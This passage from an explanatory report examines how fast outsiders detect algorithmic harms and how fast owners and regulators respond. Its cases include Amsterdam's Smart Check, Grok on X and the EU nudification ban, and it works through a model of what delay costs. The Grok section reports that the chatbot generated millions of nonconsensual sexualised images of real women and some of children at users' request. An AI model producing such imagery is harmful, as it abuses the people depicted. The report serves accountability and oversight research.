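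This was an internal test, so it isn't an example of outsiders stopping a system. Journalists used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed applicants, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports. Their work lets other cities learn from the failure, but it played no part in Amsterdam's decision.

### Counting Grok's images

Outsiders can measure a public chatbot's output much sooner. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies publicly to users' requests. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that on 29 December 2025 X launched a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children.

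Two days later Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the posts it was watching, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The European research group AI Forensics then collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis. An AI model sorted the images, and a manual check of 100 gave similar proportions.

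Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The largest estimates came on 22 January, when Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

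The campaign group CCDH estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images over 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH then applied this share to a total of 4.6 million images.

The estimates are closer than they appear. CCDH included men and children, while the journalists counted only women. In the AI Forensics sample, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people were women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in about 43% of all the images (0.53 × 0.81), close to the journalists' 41%.

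CCDH's figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes by the AI classifier. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also notes that CCDH didn't look at users' requests, so CCDH's total includes invented people as well as altered photographs and is not a count of victims. Even without a precise figure, the problem was clearly enormous.

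X and the EU responded on very different timescales.

| Date | Event | Days after the first count |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Copyleaks' count | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | AI Forensics publishes its report | 5 |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits image creation to paying users | 8 or 9 |
| 14 January | X adds restrictions on undressing real people | 14 |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree on a ban | 127 |
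| 27 July | The law containing the ban enters into force | 208 |
| 2 December | The ban applies | 336 |

AI Forensics repeated its measurement, which few auditors do. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This is good evidence that X's restrictions worked on X, but Grok's website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity. The outside counts covered Grok's public account on X, where X's restrictions were strictest.

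The counts probably added to the pressure on X, but how much is hard to say because women had also complained publicly and governments had begun investigations. By 3 January, before most of the counts came out, a post from Grok's account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The two largest estimates can't have caused the main restrictions because they appeared afterwards.

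X also had a reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Limiting the feature to paying customers reduced the number of images but also let X charge for the feature.

The EU's ban on nudification apps took 11 months, even though legislators could add it to an existing bill. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) notes that the Commission had proposed that bill in November 2025, before the scandal. The European Parliament asked in March for the ban to be added, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A ban that needed its own bill would probably have taken longer. The ban covers nonconsensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

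### What a delay costs

Suppose a welfare system wrongly refuses 500 people a month. Auditors discover the problem at the end of month 12, and the agency removes the system at the end of month 24. By then it has harmed 500 × 24 = 12,000 people, half of them after the discovery. The table shows what happens if the audit comes sooner, the agency acts faster, or both.

| Discovery | Removal | People harmed | Harmed after discovery |
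|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 24 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Month 6 | Month 18 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Month 12 | Month 13 | 6,500 | 500 |
| Month 6 | Month 7 | 3,500 | 500 |

Discovering a harm a month sooner spares as many people as responding to it a month faster. But if the agency still takes a year to respond, finding the harm six months earlier spares only 3,000 people. Systems that use individual reports to warn of a pattern can shorten only the time to discovery.

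The loss grows faster than the number of people if each refusal costs someone a monthly payment. Suppose the agency restores everyone's payments when it removes the system. People refused at the start will have missed about 24 payments and people refused at the end almost none, so the average is 12. If r is the number of refusals a month and T is the number of months until removal, the total is:

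missed payments = rT × T/2 = rT²/2

A 24-month delay leads to 500 × 24² / 2 = 144,000 missed payments, and a 12-month delay leads to 36,000. Halving the delay halves the number of people harmed but prevents three-quarters of the missed payments. If the agency never restores the payments, the losses continue after the system is shut down.

A product that spreads quickly can do this much damage in hours, so a two-week response, which would be excellent for a welfare agency, was far too slow for Grok. Grok posted an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. At that rate, it would have posted about 600,000 in the three days between AI Forensics' report and the first limit on who could create images.

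### Which remedies shorten the delay?

No study has directly compared remedies for delay, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The strongest evidence supports publishing a system before anyone uses it. In Missouri, outsiders had the algorithm and time to test it. In Pittsburgh, the police tried out predictive software for 20 months before a research paper revealed that it existed. Students then had to request records to find out how the city had introduced it.

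A public register can give outsiders this notice, but a short entry doesn't let them test the system. Amsterdam's entry described Smart Check and said that the city had analysed its bias, but the journalists had to request the model versions and data separately. A register also depends on owners listing the right systems. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the Act had assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

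Testing before deployment worked in Missouri and partly worked in Amsterdam. It is less reliable when the company runs the test or supplies the evidence. Raji and colleagues observe that the US Food and Drug Administration largely relied on companies' own benchmarks to assess medical AI, which used limited historical data. Independent testers can also miss a harm. Before *Gender Shades*, the US government's regular tests of face recognition didn't measure differences between demographic groups.

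European regulators have begun to challenge companies' own risk assessments. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a CCDH post, reports that the Commission provisionally found Meta's assessment of risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta hadn't properly considered outside evidence. The Commission also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over an assessment that used general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service. If companies have to address outside findings in these assessments, auditors may have more influence before a harm spreads. But X could still keep outsiders from producing such findings. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the platform blocked AlgorithmWatch's research beyond Grok into AI-generated sexual images.

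Once a harm is discovered, a power to suspend the system would do most to reduce it. In the welfare example, suspension at month 12 would prevent up to 6,000 wrongful refusals over the following year. The number depends on what replaces the system. If staff deciding by hand wrongly refused 300 people a month, suspension would prevent only 200 wrongful refusals a month, or 2,400 over the year. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners plan and budget for a fallback, which would also make them less afraid to suspend a system on early evidence.

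Existing legal powers have a mixed record of stopping harm early. The court order in Idaho stopped the cuts while the case continued, but only after people had found lawyers and sued. The drugstore chain Rite Aid stopped using face recognition in 2020 after a Reuters investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission imposed a five-year ban three years later. Governments moved faster against Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes how Indonesia blocked it and other governments threatened action while X was tightening its restrictions. The threats probably helped, though X also faced public criticism at the time.

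A power to suspend a system works only if somebody is ready to use it. The EU's ban on nudification tools carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). On the day it took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

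Automatic review of past decisions helps people for whom every other remedy comes too late, and it can be quick. In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to set A-level grades during the pandemic, then withdrew those grades within a week of the results and used teachers' assessments instead. Students didn't have to prove individually that the algorithm had treated them unfairly. The boards knew which students were affected and already had the teachers' assessments.

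Most people have had to rely on lawsuits or special payments. Idaho's settlement restored the original budgets of everyone whose care the algorithm had cut. In Arkansas, three people who sued received $460,000 between them, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. The money compensates families but can't undo what happened to them while they stood accused.

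A review is easiest when the institution has kept its records and can still grant what it refused. A welfare agency can recalculate a payment and send the money it owes. An employer can find the applicants its software wrongly rejected, but by then it has usually given the job to someone else.
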